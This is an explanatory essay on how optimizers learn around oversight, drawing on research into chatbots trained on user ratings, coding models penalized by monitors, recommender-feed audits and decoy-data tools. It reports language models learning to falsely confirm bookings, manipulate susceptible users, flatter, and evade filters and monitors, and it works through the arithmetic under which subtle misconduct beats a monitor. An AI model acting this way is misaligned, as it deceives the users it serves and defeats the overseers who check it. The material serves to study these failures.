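# Oversight that the overseen system can observe and learn around

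## How a correction becomes a training signal

An optimizer is any process that changes its behaviour to raise a score, such as a learning algorithm, a firm seeking profit or a student seeking marks. Oversight is any check, correction or countermeasure meant to restrain an optimizer. Most oversight reacts visibly when it finds something, for example by taking points off, blocking a message or triggering a fine. An optimizer that can learn from these reactions can also learn what goes unpunished. It may respond by behaving well, or it may learn around the check, which means changing its behaviour so that the check reacts less while the unwanted behaviour continues.

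*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, a chatbot tries to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to report a successful booking. The researchers then had another language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones from the training data. The chatbot stopped giving false confirmations and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This also avoided bad ratings, and the filtering model was worse at recognising it.

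The chatbot learned to get past the filter, though nobody programmed it to. The filter changed which conversations the model trained on, and the misconduct that survived was the kind the filter detected least well.

The ratings are a training signal, which is information that changes what a learning system does next. Once the filter determines which ratings count, its verdicts are part of the signal too. The filter is a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that scores behaviour for signs of misconduct. The training is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely.

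Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes an example from a traffic simulation where the reward was average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, which raised the average because traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

In principle, nearly all scoring is open to this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, across all possible policies (rules for choosing actions, including randomized ones), an imperfect stand-in meets that standard only if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes it useless for training. Subtracting a monitor's score from the reward produces another imperfect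 stand-in, so the theorem still applies. The theorem proves that some change of policy would raise the stand-in reward while lowering the true one, but not that a given learner will find it.

### Three conditions

Learning around a check depends on three conditions:

- The check's verdicts reach the learning process in some form.
- The unwanted behaviour still pays better than honest work, after penalties.
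- Some version of that behaviour trips the check less often than the others.

The booking chatbot met all of these conditions. If the verdicts never reach the optimizer, it has nothing to adapt to. If misconduct loses money even when hidden as well as possible, adapting leads to honesty. If every version of the misconduct trips the check equally often, switching versions doesn't make detection less likely.

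Meeting the conditions does not guarantee the outcome, because the optimizer also has to find the less visible version by chance. That requirement offers only limited protection. Williams and colleagues started from a model that already had safety training and used a method that explores only by random sampling, yet harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

### Three routes for the verdicts

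A correction most directly becomes a training signal by changing the system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A penalty makes the penalized output less likely next time, even if nothing in the model represents the monitor. Using a monitor this way "creates a feedback loop", according to *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's experiments trained a coding model with a heavy penalty from a simple text-based monitor. The monitor was scored on a scale where 1 means it always rates cheats as more suspicious than honest solutions and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. By step 240, its score had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, which means it usually rated cheats as less suspicious than honest solutions. Cheating climbed back to 46% of the passing solutions. A different monitor that was not used in that training run still flagged 96% of the cheats.

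An optimizer can also adapt to oversight by using what it knows while acting, without any change to its parameters. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books. The paper argues that keeping the rule secret offers limited protection, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who gets in.

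Language models can combine these two routes. Williams and colleagues trained models in a therapy-style setting where only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice. During training, the models learned to identify those users from cues in the conversation, and they behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

The remaining route is through the developers. If a company never trains on the monitor but fixes the problems it finds and ships the versions that pass, the problems that survive are the ones the monitor misses. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which concerns monitors that read a model's written reasoning, argues that this too is selection pressure.

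*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) works out how strong that pressure is in an invented case. A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 90% of them produce a misaligned one, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. Every misaligned AI that fails the test is similar to another misaligned AI that passes. If the developer penalizes failure during training, training will probably produce that similar AI instead. Passing is then no evidence of alignment, and the chance of an aligned AI stays at about 10%. Suppose the developer instead runs the test only after training, discards any AI that fails and tries another idea. Out of 100 ideas, 9 of the 10 aligned AIs pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so an AI that passes is aligned half the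 time.

So selection by developers is much gentler than a penalty, in this case at least, but it isn't harmless. The 9 misaligned survivors are exactly the ones that the test fails to detect, which is the *Roadmap*'s point. Real developers also use earlier scores to choose what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random. MacDermott concedes this, and it moves them some way towards training on the test. One commenter objected that the ideas on such a list probably succeed or fail together, in which case redrawing helps less than the calculation suggests. The 50% figure also depends on generous assumptions. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, it drops to about 2%.

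None of this settles whether penalties are a mistake. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a forum post that collects arguments on both sides, accepts that training on a stand-in for good behaviour also rewards some hidden misbehaviour. But it notes that current methods for making language models helpful and honest already train on such stand-ins, mostly human or model judgments of the output, and it considers the results fairly good so far. The disagreement is over how much of the improvement is real and how much is concealment, and the training score cannot be used to tell them apart because both raise it.

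### The arithmetic of a penalty

When a monitor feeds directly into training, the objective usually has this form:

**score = task reward − penalty weight × monitor score**

The penalty weight determines whether misconduct still raises the reward. In the coding experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the task reward was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing them, and the monitor score ran from 0 to 1. With a weight of 1 or less, a cheat that the monitor detects can still score higher than an honest attempt that failed. In one set of runs, cheats made up 82% of passing solutions with no penalty, 81% with a weight of 0.5, 30% with a weight of 1, and 3% with a weight of 10. With longer training, the share fell to zero at a weight of 1 but stayed high at 0.5.

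Whether a system learns to hack depends as much on the expected reward for honest work as on the size of the penalty, and that reward depends on how good the system is at the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) calculates the expected rewards of hacking and of trying to solve the problem for a coding model facing a monitor that was right 90% of the time. Hacking came to 0.8 and trying to about 1.25, given a success rate of roughly 35%. The expected reward for trying would be lower for a weaker model, and Wong and colleagues did find that adding easier problems to the training could reduce hacking.

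The third condition, that some version of the misconduct trips the check less, is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let misconduct earn 1 and honest work 0.5, and let getting caught cost 2. Misconduct comes in an obvious form and a subtle form. Here is what each behaviour is worth under two monitors, assuming for now that neither ever flags honest work:

| Behaviour | Uneven monitor (catches 90% of obvious, 10% of subtle) | Even monitor (catches 50% of each) |
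|---|---|---|
| Obvious misconduct | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 |
| Subtle misconduct | 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 |
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Optimizing against the uneven monitor produces subtle misbehavior, while optimizing against the even one produces honest work. Both monitors have the same average catch rate, 50%, across the two forms of misbehavior.

A test before training could easily favour the wrong monitor. Suppose that 95% of the misconduct is obvious at the start. The uneven monitor then catches 86% of all misconduct and the even monitor only 50%, so most people would pick the uneven one. Once the optimizer has shifted to less obvious misconduct, the uneven monitor catches only 10%. Under the rewards assumed here, misconduct stops being worthwhile when the monitor catches it more than a quarter of the time, so a monitor has to exceed that rate even on the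 form it catches least. Wong and colleagues created an even monitor artificially by making its errors random, which left no pattern to learn.

The overseer could keep the uneven monitor and raise the fine. A fine above 5 would deter subtle misconduct if the monitor never flagged honest work. But real monitors do flag honest work, so a larger fine penalizes that too. Honest work is the better choice only if the fine, multiplied by the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, exceeds 0.5. If the monitor flags 5% of honest work, the fine has to exceed 10. If it flags honest work as often as subtle misconduct, no fine is large enough. An even monitor also fails if it flags at random. If it flags half of everything, honest work is worth −0.5 and misconduct 0.

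### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A monitor's catch rate is a regularity of this sort, measured on behaviour that nobody had yet selected for passing the monitor.

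Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail when it is optimized. Choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for noise that happened to raise the score. Pushing the measure to extremes can take a system outside the range where the measure tracks the goal. Intervening on the measure can break the causal link that made it informative. An agent with its own goals can also exploit the measure, for example by deciding what to select for after seeing what the regulator has chosen. Only this last mechanism requires an opponent, so a system can end up in a monitor's blind spot without planning to.

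Optimizing a measure does not always make the true goal collapse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models the true goal as the measure plus a discrepancy. As the measure increases, the goal falls to its minimum in the strong case, but in the benign case it keeps improving even though the measure stops tracking it.

### Who moves last

When an overseer commits to a fixed rule, an optimizer that sees the rule can adapt to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the leader publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each applicant may then alter their features, which lowers their payoff. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected games the rule only when the changes needed for acceptance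 lower their payoff by less than 2.

The leader can make the same calculation. A school that expects parents to buy books can set the bar high enough that buying the books needed to clear it isn't worth the money. For a broad family of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for finding a rule of this kind that is close to the best possible. In their tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, such a rule beat a standard classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming.

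Going first can be an advantage. Conitzer (2017), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows that a leader who commits to a randomized strategy does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's. This holds if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour or the leader can induce it to do so. The follower learns the probability of each action but not which one will be drawn, so random checks can still work when the overseen system knows about them.

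Which side leads depends on how quickly each adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) uses a spam filter as its example. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If it retrains every couple of hours and the spammers adapt once a week, the filter adapts to the spammers, who have to plan for how their next batch of emails will change it. Quick retraining does not end the gaming, though. Ride-share drivers have coordinated to log off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

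A monitor that stays frozen through a training run gives the model time to adapt to it, like the filter left in place for months. The coding model of Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps and had a chance to adapt at each one. Retraining the monitor during the run would let it adapt too, but this carries its own risk. The AI researcher Neel Nanda, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, worries about doing this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. He expects that developers who train against a frozen probe can probably still train a fresh one afterwards to check the result. Refitting the probe every hundred steps might teach the model to stop representing its misconduct in any form that a probe can read.

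## Recommenders and chatbots that learn from users' objections

Social media companies keep retraining their recommendation systems on what users do, so users who correct a feed also supply its training data. When a user presses "Not interested" on a video to try to restrain the feed, that press is added to a much larger set of data about what the same user watched, skipped and liked.

Researchers call a like, a dislike or a press of "Not interested" an explicit signal. Implicit signals come from ordinary use, especially how long someone watches a video before scrolling on. TikTok relies heavily on implicit signals for its main feed, the For You page. It advises users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026).

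Outsiders don't know how much each signal counts. In a simplified feed, each video that the system could show next might get a score like this:

**score = expected seconds watched − penalty × chance that the user objects**

In an invented example, the system predicts that a user will watch a cooking video for 40 seconds and the best alternative for 25. The user presses "Not interested" on several cooking videos, and the estimated chance of another objection rises from zero to 20%. With a penalty of 50, a cooking video scores 30 and still ranks above the alternative. With a penalty of 100, it scores 20 and drops out of the feed. If the user later watches a few cooking videos to the end, the estimated chance of an objection might fall to 10%. With the penalty still at 100, the score would rise back to 30, and cooking videos would return to the feed.

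A system like this uses an objection as one input when it predicts engagement, and enough watching can outweigh the objection. Researchers have had to test how much real objections count by pressing the buttons and observing the results.

### The TikTok audit

Kaplan and colleagues ran TikTok's phone app on emulated Android devices, using scripts to scroll and press buttons. Accounts with different histories get different feeds, so it is hard to tell whether pressing a button caused a later difference between them. The team therefore cloned accounts by recording the viewing data that one account sent to TikTok and sending the same data from new accounts, which gave them all the same history. As a check, they compared a cooking account with four clones. All five received cooking videos at statistically indistinguishable rates, well above the rate for three accounts with no history.

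The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs per topic. Each run had three phases, and in each phase every account scrolled through 200 videos.

In the first phase, an account built up an interest in a topic by searching for it, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every video on the topic that appeared in its feed while skipping the rest within two seconds. In the second phase, four clones of that account tried to remove the topic from their feeds. Two skipped everything, and the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". In the third phase, one account from each pair carried on as before and the other went back to watching the topic.

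A smaller test on cooking gives an idea of the size of the effect. Accounts that kept watching cooking videos got them 30.5% of the time. For accounts that skipped everything the figure was 16%, and for accounts that pressed the button it was 4.75%, which was not significantly different from an account that had never shown an interest. These are the results of the main runs:

| Topic | Share of feed, no interest shown | Share of feed after phase 1 | Button beat skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after the button |
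|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Kaplan and colleagues found that the button worked better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs, with no significant difference in the other five. The topic returned in eleven runs after skipping and in five after using the button.

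The researchers counted a topic as having returned when the account that resumed watching got significantly more of it than the account that kept objecting. The resuming accounts stopped objecting and also watched every video they recognised as being on the topic. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, an article from the researchers' university, suggests that topics can reappear within minutes once users stop pressing "Not Interested". But the experiment had no accounts that only stopped objecting, so it shows that topics returned when viewing resumed, not whether they would have returned otherwise.

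The test for a return was also strict, so smaller returns could have gone unnoticed. Each comparison set one account against one other at the 99% confidence level, and a rise from 10 topic videos to 20 in a feed of 200 would not have counted.

Part of the button's advantage in the third phase may come from reduced exposure, since an account with few cooking videos left in its feed has few chances to watch one and revive the interest.

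The bots also behaved more consistently than people do, pressing the button on every topic video they recognised and never picking up a new interest that might have crowded out the old one. A language model decided which videos were on topic, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking ones. Real users may not find the button, because TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press. TikTok had not replied to Northeastern Global News when the article appeared.

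### Earlier audits of YouTube

The nonprofit Mozilla ran a much larger test on YouTube between December 2021 and June 2022. Its *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. A random draw determined whether the button sent YouTube a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history, or nothing. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

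Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) found that every option somewhat reduced unwanted recommendations compared with the button that sent no feedback. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of them, removal from the watch history 29%, a dislike 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

These percentages come from pairs of videos that research assistants compared by hand, many of which Mozilla had picked using a model that predicted similarity. They are useful for comparing buttons, but they don't show how much of a typical feed was unwanted. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that about 2.3% of all later recommendations resembled a rejected video in the group whose button did nothing. The same analysis found that "Don't recommend channel" cut the rejected channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to about 0.1%, although the button's name suggests a complete block.

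YouTube rejected the study's premise. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. She added that Mozilla had failed to consider how YouTube's systems work. Both comments appear in Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*.

This is a fair objection to Mozilla's measure. If "Not interested" is supposed to remove only one video, recommending a similar video the next day is not a malfunction. The objection is weaker for the channel button, which has a narrow and obvious purpose. Even there, Mozilla could not rule out that some participants had gone back and watched the channel.

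Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) found a very different figure for "Not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. In August 2022, they ran 140 bots on four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left and the political right. Each bot watched 40 videos on its topic and then applied a single remedy 40 times. Pressing "Not interested" on homepage recommendations cut the topic's share of the homepage by 88% on average, compared with 77% for deleting videos from the watch history and 49% for "Don't recommend channel".

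The 88% includes channels on which the bots had never pressed the button. Whatever YouTube intended, repeated use of "Not interested" nearly filtered a topic out of the homepage, but no remedy had a significant effect on the pages where videos play. The samples were small, with five bots and 50 homepage recommendations for each combination of topic and remedy, but the drop for "Not interested" was significant in all four topics.

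The gap between 11% and 88% probably has several causes. The bots kept pressing until they had made 40 attempts, while the Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each. The bots had also just filled their accounts with a single topic and watched nothing while clearing it out, whereas the volunteers kept using YouTube as usual. Mozilla's figures also include recommendations beside a playing video, where its data showed that the buttons worked less well than on the homepage.

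### Why unwanted videos come back

Objections often seem to fail, possibly because the system gives the buttons little weight, relearns an interest from what people watch, or has learned to work around their resistance.

The bot studies rule out one explanation of Mozilla's results, that such buttons always have little effect. In the TikTok cooking test, the accounts watched each cooking video before marking it "Not Interested", and the negative signal outweighed the positive signal from watching. But a button may still have little effect in a particular place or when someone presses it only once. On YouTube's video pages, the video that is playing seems to matter far more than earlier objections. Neither bot study measured the effect of a single press.

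The TikTok audit supports relearning most directly, because the accounts in the third phase shared a history and differed only in whether they resumed watching. The evidence for YouTube is weaker. Liu and colleagues stopped their bots once the clearing-out was done, so they did not test the effect of renewed viewing. For their bots that only refreshed the homepage, the topic's share did not change significantly, so the interest did not fade by itself over the few hours of a run. Mozilla concedes that its volunteers' later viewing may have justified some of the repeat recommendations, and its study design could not distinguish that from the effect of a weak button.

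The remaining explanation is that the system has learned around the objections by showing the unwanted material in forms that draw fewer of them. In the formula above, suppose the penalty is 100 and the system finds a comedy sketch set in a restaurant kitchen. It expects the user to watch for 35 seconds, with a 5% chance of an objection. The sketch scores 30 and goes into the feed, while an ordinary cooking video scores only 20. If the user wanted to stop thinking about food, the system has learned around their objections, because it is still showing them food in a form they are less likely to reject. If they were only tired of recipes, the sketch is a sensible correction.

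After bots on YouTube had used "Don't recommend channel", almost nothing on their topic came from the rejected channels, but videos on the topic from other channels still made up 16% to 24% of their homepage. This result is not enough to show evasion, because a plain blocklist would produce the same pattern. It removes the named channels, and the next most similar ones move up.

None of the audits can detect whether a recommender learns around objections, because they count videos by topic or similarity and observe the system from outside. A proper test would compare a recommender trained on objections with one trained without them. Otherwise, researchers could follow people who object often, over months, to see whether their feeds shift towards versions of the topic that draw fewer objections. Auditors lack the data for this, which the companies hold. The published evidence therefore supports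 relearning on TikTok and weak buttons in parts of YouTube, but does not show whether either system learns around objections.

### Users who steer the algorithm

Users adapt as well. Many of them have a theory about what the algorithm counts, and they act on it.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed results for 657. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs. The player always chose songs at random, regardless of what participants did, and only the instructions varied. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got neither message.

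Those who read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who read about listening time. Participants given no information fell in between. So people cut back on likes when they believed something else counted, even though their instructions had not mentioned likes.

The experiment also led half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half to believe they were helping researchers learn what the general public likes. The first group gave up some listening pleasure to teach the system faster. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the second group, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song.

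Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the algorithm mattered most to participants who expected recommendations, a result they call surprising. It should have mattered most to them if people adjust their behaviour to get better recommendations. Some participants may have done what the instructions seemed to ask for, but that can't explain everything, because the promise of recommendations changed behaviours that no instruction mentioned, such as clicks on the player's pause and rewind controls.

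In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in daily life. This figure is rough because a language model sorted the answers, and its totals varied considerably between runs. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others avoided clicking "like" on songs they enjoyed so they wouldn't get too many similar ones. A few played music they disliked just to confuse the system, doing by hand what decoy-data tools do automatically.

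This makes the company's data harder to interpret. A thumbs-up can mean "I like this song" or "I hate this song but want more of the genre". When a company tries out a new algorithm, likes may go up because its suggestions are worse and users are trying to change them, but the company will probably conclude that users prefer the new version.

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) analyse the consequences using a Stackelberg game in which the platform leads and the user follows. As long as the algorithm stays the same and both sides want similar things, users' steering can help the platform by giving it information it would otherwise miss. Problems arise when the platform uses the data for anything else, because behaviour under one algorithm no longer predicts behaviour under another. Giving the platform a richer set of models of its users, which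 would normally help, can also make its results worse.

A platform might respond by switching to a signal that users aren't yet steering, such as how fast they scroll, but that works only until they find out. The three researchers instead propose an algorithm that gives users no reason to steer, for instance by letting them choose between several algorithms or tell the platform directly what they want. A feedback button that reliably works as labeled therefore also gives the company cleaner data. When a button has little effect, people look for workarounds, and the system then trains on those as well.

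### Chatbots trained on ratings

A chatbot can influence the person who rates it far more directly than a feed can, because it talks to them. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot on such ratings in their 2024 experiments, which produced the ticket-booking chatbot.

The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if the user had given them a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if the user had given them a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both sets before starting the next round.

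Besides booking, there were three settings, and the chatbot went wrong in each:

- **Therapy talk:** It encouraged users who wanted to drink, gamble or steal, because they rated encouragement highly.
- **Advice on risky actions:** It played down the drawbacks when users were undecided about something harmful, such as starting to smoke.
- **Political questions:** It agreed strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

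The chatbot that singled out the susceptible 2% of therapy users had an easy task, because each user came with a short profile that described susceptible users as, for example, easy for the therapist to convince. So the team tried other cues, with susceptible users making up half of the population. When the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it had to judge from the user's replies and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

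Training on ratings rewarded the chatbot for finding any cue that predicted a good rating for bad advice, so it did not need a concept of gullibility.

This kind of targeting is hard to catch with general tests. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. The test questions contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour.

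Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made this problem worse. Even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the fix had worked.

### Filtering the flagged conversations

The team's other remedy was to filter the training conversations with the language model GPT-4o-mini. Dropping flagged examples from training instead of penalizing them is called screening, and researchers have since tested it in other RL experiments. The team tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the flagged conversations and used them as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was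 clearly the best.

The filter failed in two ways, depending on the setting. In the therapy and political settings it worked well, and the conversations that passed were much milder than the chatbot's usual output, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. It had trained only on borderline cases, such as mild encouragement of a bad idea, yet it went on to behave more harmfully than in any of those examples.

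The filter let many problematic conversations through in the booking and advice settings. It missed the chatbot's attempts to talk users out of a trip, and in the advice setting it had trouble recognising gentle nudges that still led users to take the harmful action. Williams and colleagues had expected it to do better, particularly for bookings, where they had shown it the error messages that users could not see and told it that hiding such errors was a form of deception.

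The two failures need different fixes. A sharper filter would help with bookings, where the problem was what the filter missed. In the therapy setting, a sharper one would also have to reject borderline conversations, including some that a reasonable reviewer would consider harmless.

### How far the simulations carry over

Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users. These were prompted language models, whose habits may be easier for a chatbot to exploit than a person's. Some of the settings also made harmful behavior more likely to emerge. The booking tool nearly always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. GPT-4o-mini both served as the filter and measured most of the harm, so manipulation too subtle for it to detect in either role would not appear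 in the results.

Other features of the set-up probably understate the risk. The training method explored new behaviour only by chance, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes manipulation worse. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

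The researchers' main defence is the 2% result, which requires only a small minority of users to reward bad advice, as some people plausibly do. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they give little evidence of how often it would happen in a real product.

A few months later, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. In a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its automated tests had looked good and trial users had seemed to like the new version,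 although some expert testers had felt that something was off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The update lasted only days because the flattery was obvious to a great many users, and it would have been much harder to notice if the model had flattered only one user in fifty.

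## Decoy-data tools and the trackers that adapt to them

Decoy-data tools generate false searches, clicks or page visits to make a company's profile of a user less accurate. Here the user is the overseer, and the tracker, the company collecting the data, is the optimizer. The tracker earns more when it correctly predicts what people will click on or buy. If it can tell decoys from real activity, it can discard the decoys and profile the user as before.

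### How a tracker builds a profile

Most web pages contain code from companies other than the site's owner. Binns (2022), in *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things*, explains how an advertising firm uses that code to store a cookie, a small file, in the visitor's browser. When the same person opens another site with the firm's code, the browser sends the cookie back and the firm can link the two visits. The firm infers the person's interests from many linked visits.

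The profile affects the price of advertising. While a page loads, an ad exchange sends advertisers a description of the visitor, which can include inferred gender, interests and location. The advertisers' software bids, and the highest bidder's ad appears on the page. A seller of binoculars will pay more to reach someone whose profile suggests an interest in birds.

In *Your Interests According to Google*, Degeling and Herrmann (2016) measured how much Google could see by having a browser visit the links that about 500 Reddit users had posted. Google could track the browser on 81% of the pages and inferred 17 interests on average. They describe profiling as a feedback loop in which the profile determines which ads and offers people see, and people's reactions go back into the profile.

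### Decoy searches and automatic clicks

Search engines can build profiles more directly, because people type in what they want to know. In 2006, AOL published the search histories of about 650,000 users, and reporters identified at least one of them from her searches alone. That August, Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides real searches among decoys.

*TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan, 2012) describes how TrackMeNot works. The tool starts with a list of search terms from news feeds and published lists of popular searches. It picks terms at random and sends them to the search engine as decoys, by default about ten an hour. It occasionally replaces a term on the list with a phrase from a results page, so different users' lists become less alike over time. It can also send a burst of decoys when the user makes a real search,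 and it sometimes clicks on a result, avoiding the ads.

AdNauseam, by the same two developers, finds the ads on a page, hides them if the user wants, and clicks on some of them in the background. The user sets the probability of a click, from 0 to 100%. To the ad network, the user seems interested in a random assortment of products. Advertisers generally pay for each click, so the decoys also cost them money. By default, AdNauseam leaves alone the ads on sites that have promised to respect requests not to track.

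### Privacy and protest

In *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, Howe and Nissenbaum explain that they built AdNauseam both to protect privacy and to protest tracking. These aims can conflict, because decoys protect best when the tracker can't detect them, while a protest has little effect if its target doesn't notice it.

Users can set how often the tool clicks on ads. If it clicks often, the ad network will probably notice and may discard all of that user's clicks. The user has then registered an objection and escaped profiling by clicks, but everyone else's data stays clean. If the tool clicks rarely, the decoys may go unnoticed and contaminate the combined data that the network uses to profile the public. Howe and Nissenbaum call this protection of other people "social privacy". They had not tested how the setting affects detection.

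Many AdNauseam users never see the ads from sites that track them, so they have no real clicks to hide. The blocking protects them, and the decoy clicks serve only social privacy and protest.

Google banned AdNauseam from its Chrome store in January 2017 and also stopped people from installing it manually. It cited a rule that an extension must have a single clear purpose, and later objected that AdNauseam both blocked and hid content. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that most ad blockers do both and remain in the store. According to *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025), MIT Technology Review tested the extension with Nissenbaum in 2021 and found that Google's systems accepted many of the decoy clicks as legitimate and billed advertisers for them. AdNauseam therefore seems to have worked as a protest that costs advertisers money. But a billed click doesn't prove that anyone's profile changed,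 a question the developers had left for later research.

Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, reject the argument that tools that protect users poorly are still justified as a form of protest. They point out that TrackMeNot's website told users the tool would make profiling significantly harder. Someone who installs it to hide searches about an illness gains no privacy from its success as a protest.

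### How well decoys hide real searches

Early critics doubted that TrackMeNot protected anyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it "wholly ineffective at serving its stated purpose". Researchers later measured how well a search engine could separate the decoys from the real searches.

Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, chose 60 people from the AOL logs and replayed a month of their searches while TrackMeNot ran. They trained standard classifiers on each person's searches from the previous two months and on a separate sample of decoys. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. The share of real searches identified ranged from under 10% for some people to 100% for others.

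The classifier's low error rate on decoys matters more than its failure to identify half of the real searches. Suppose someone makes 60 searches a month and TrackMeNot sends ten decoys an hour around the clock, which is about 7,200 a month. At the average rates, the classifier would label about 29 real searches and one or two decoys as real. The search engine would miss about half of the real searches, but the profile it built from the rest would contain almost no decoys.

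Sending more decoys did not hide real searches any better. For one test user, the best classifier identified 56.25% of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent 30 or 600 decoys an hour.

Al-Rfou' and colleagues grouped searches by meaning, without using labelled examples, and guessed that the largest group came from the user. In two short logs of 79 and 131 searches, every search they attributed to the user was real, but they found only 15% and 25% of the real searches. In a log of 600 searches, only 12.5% of those they attributed to the user were real. *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2016) cites another study, in which a comparison with the user's earlier searches identified 45.3% of TrackMeNot queries.

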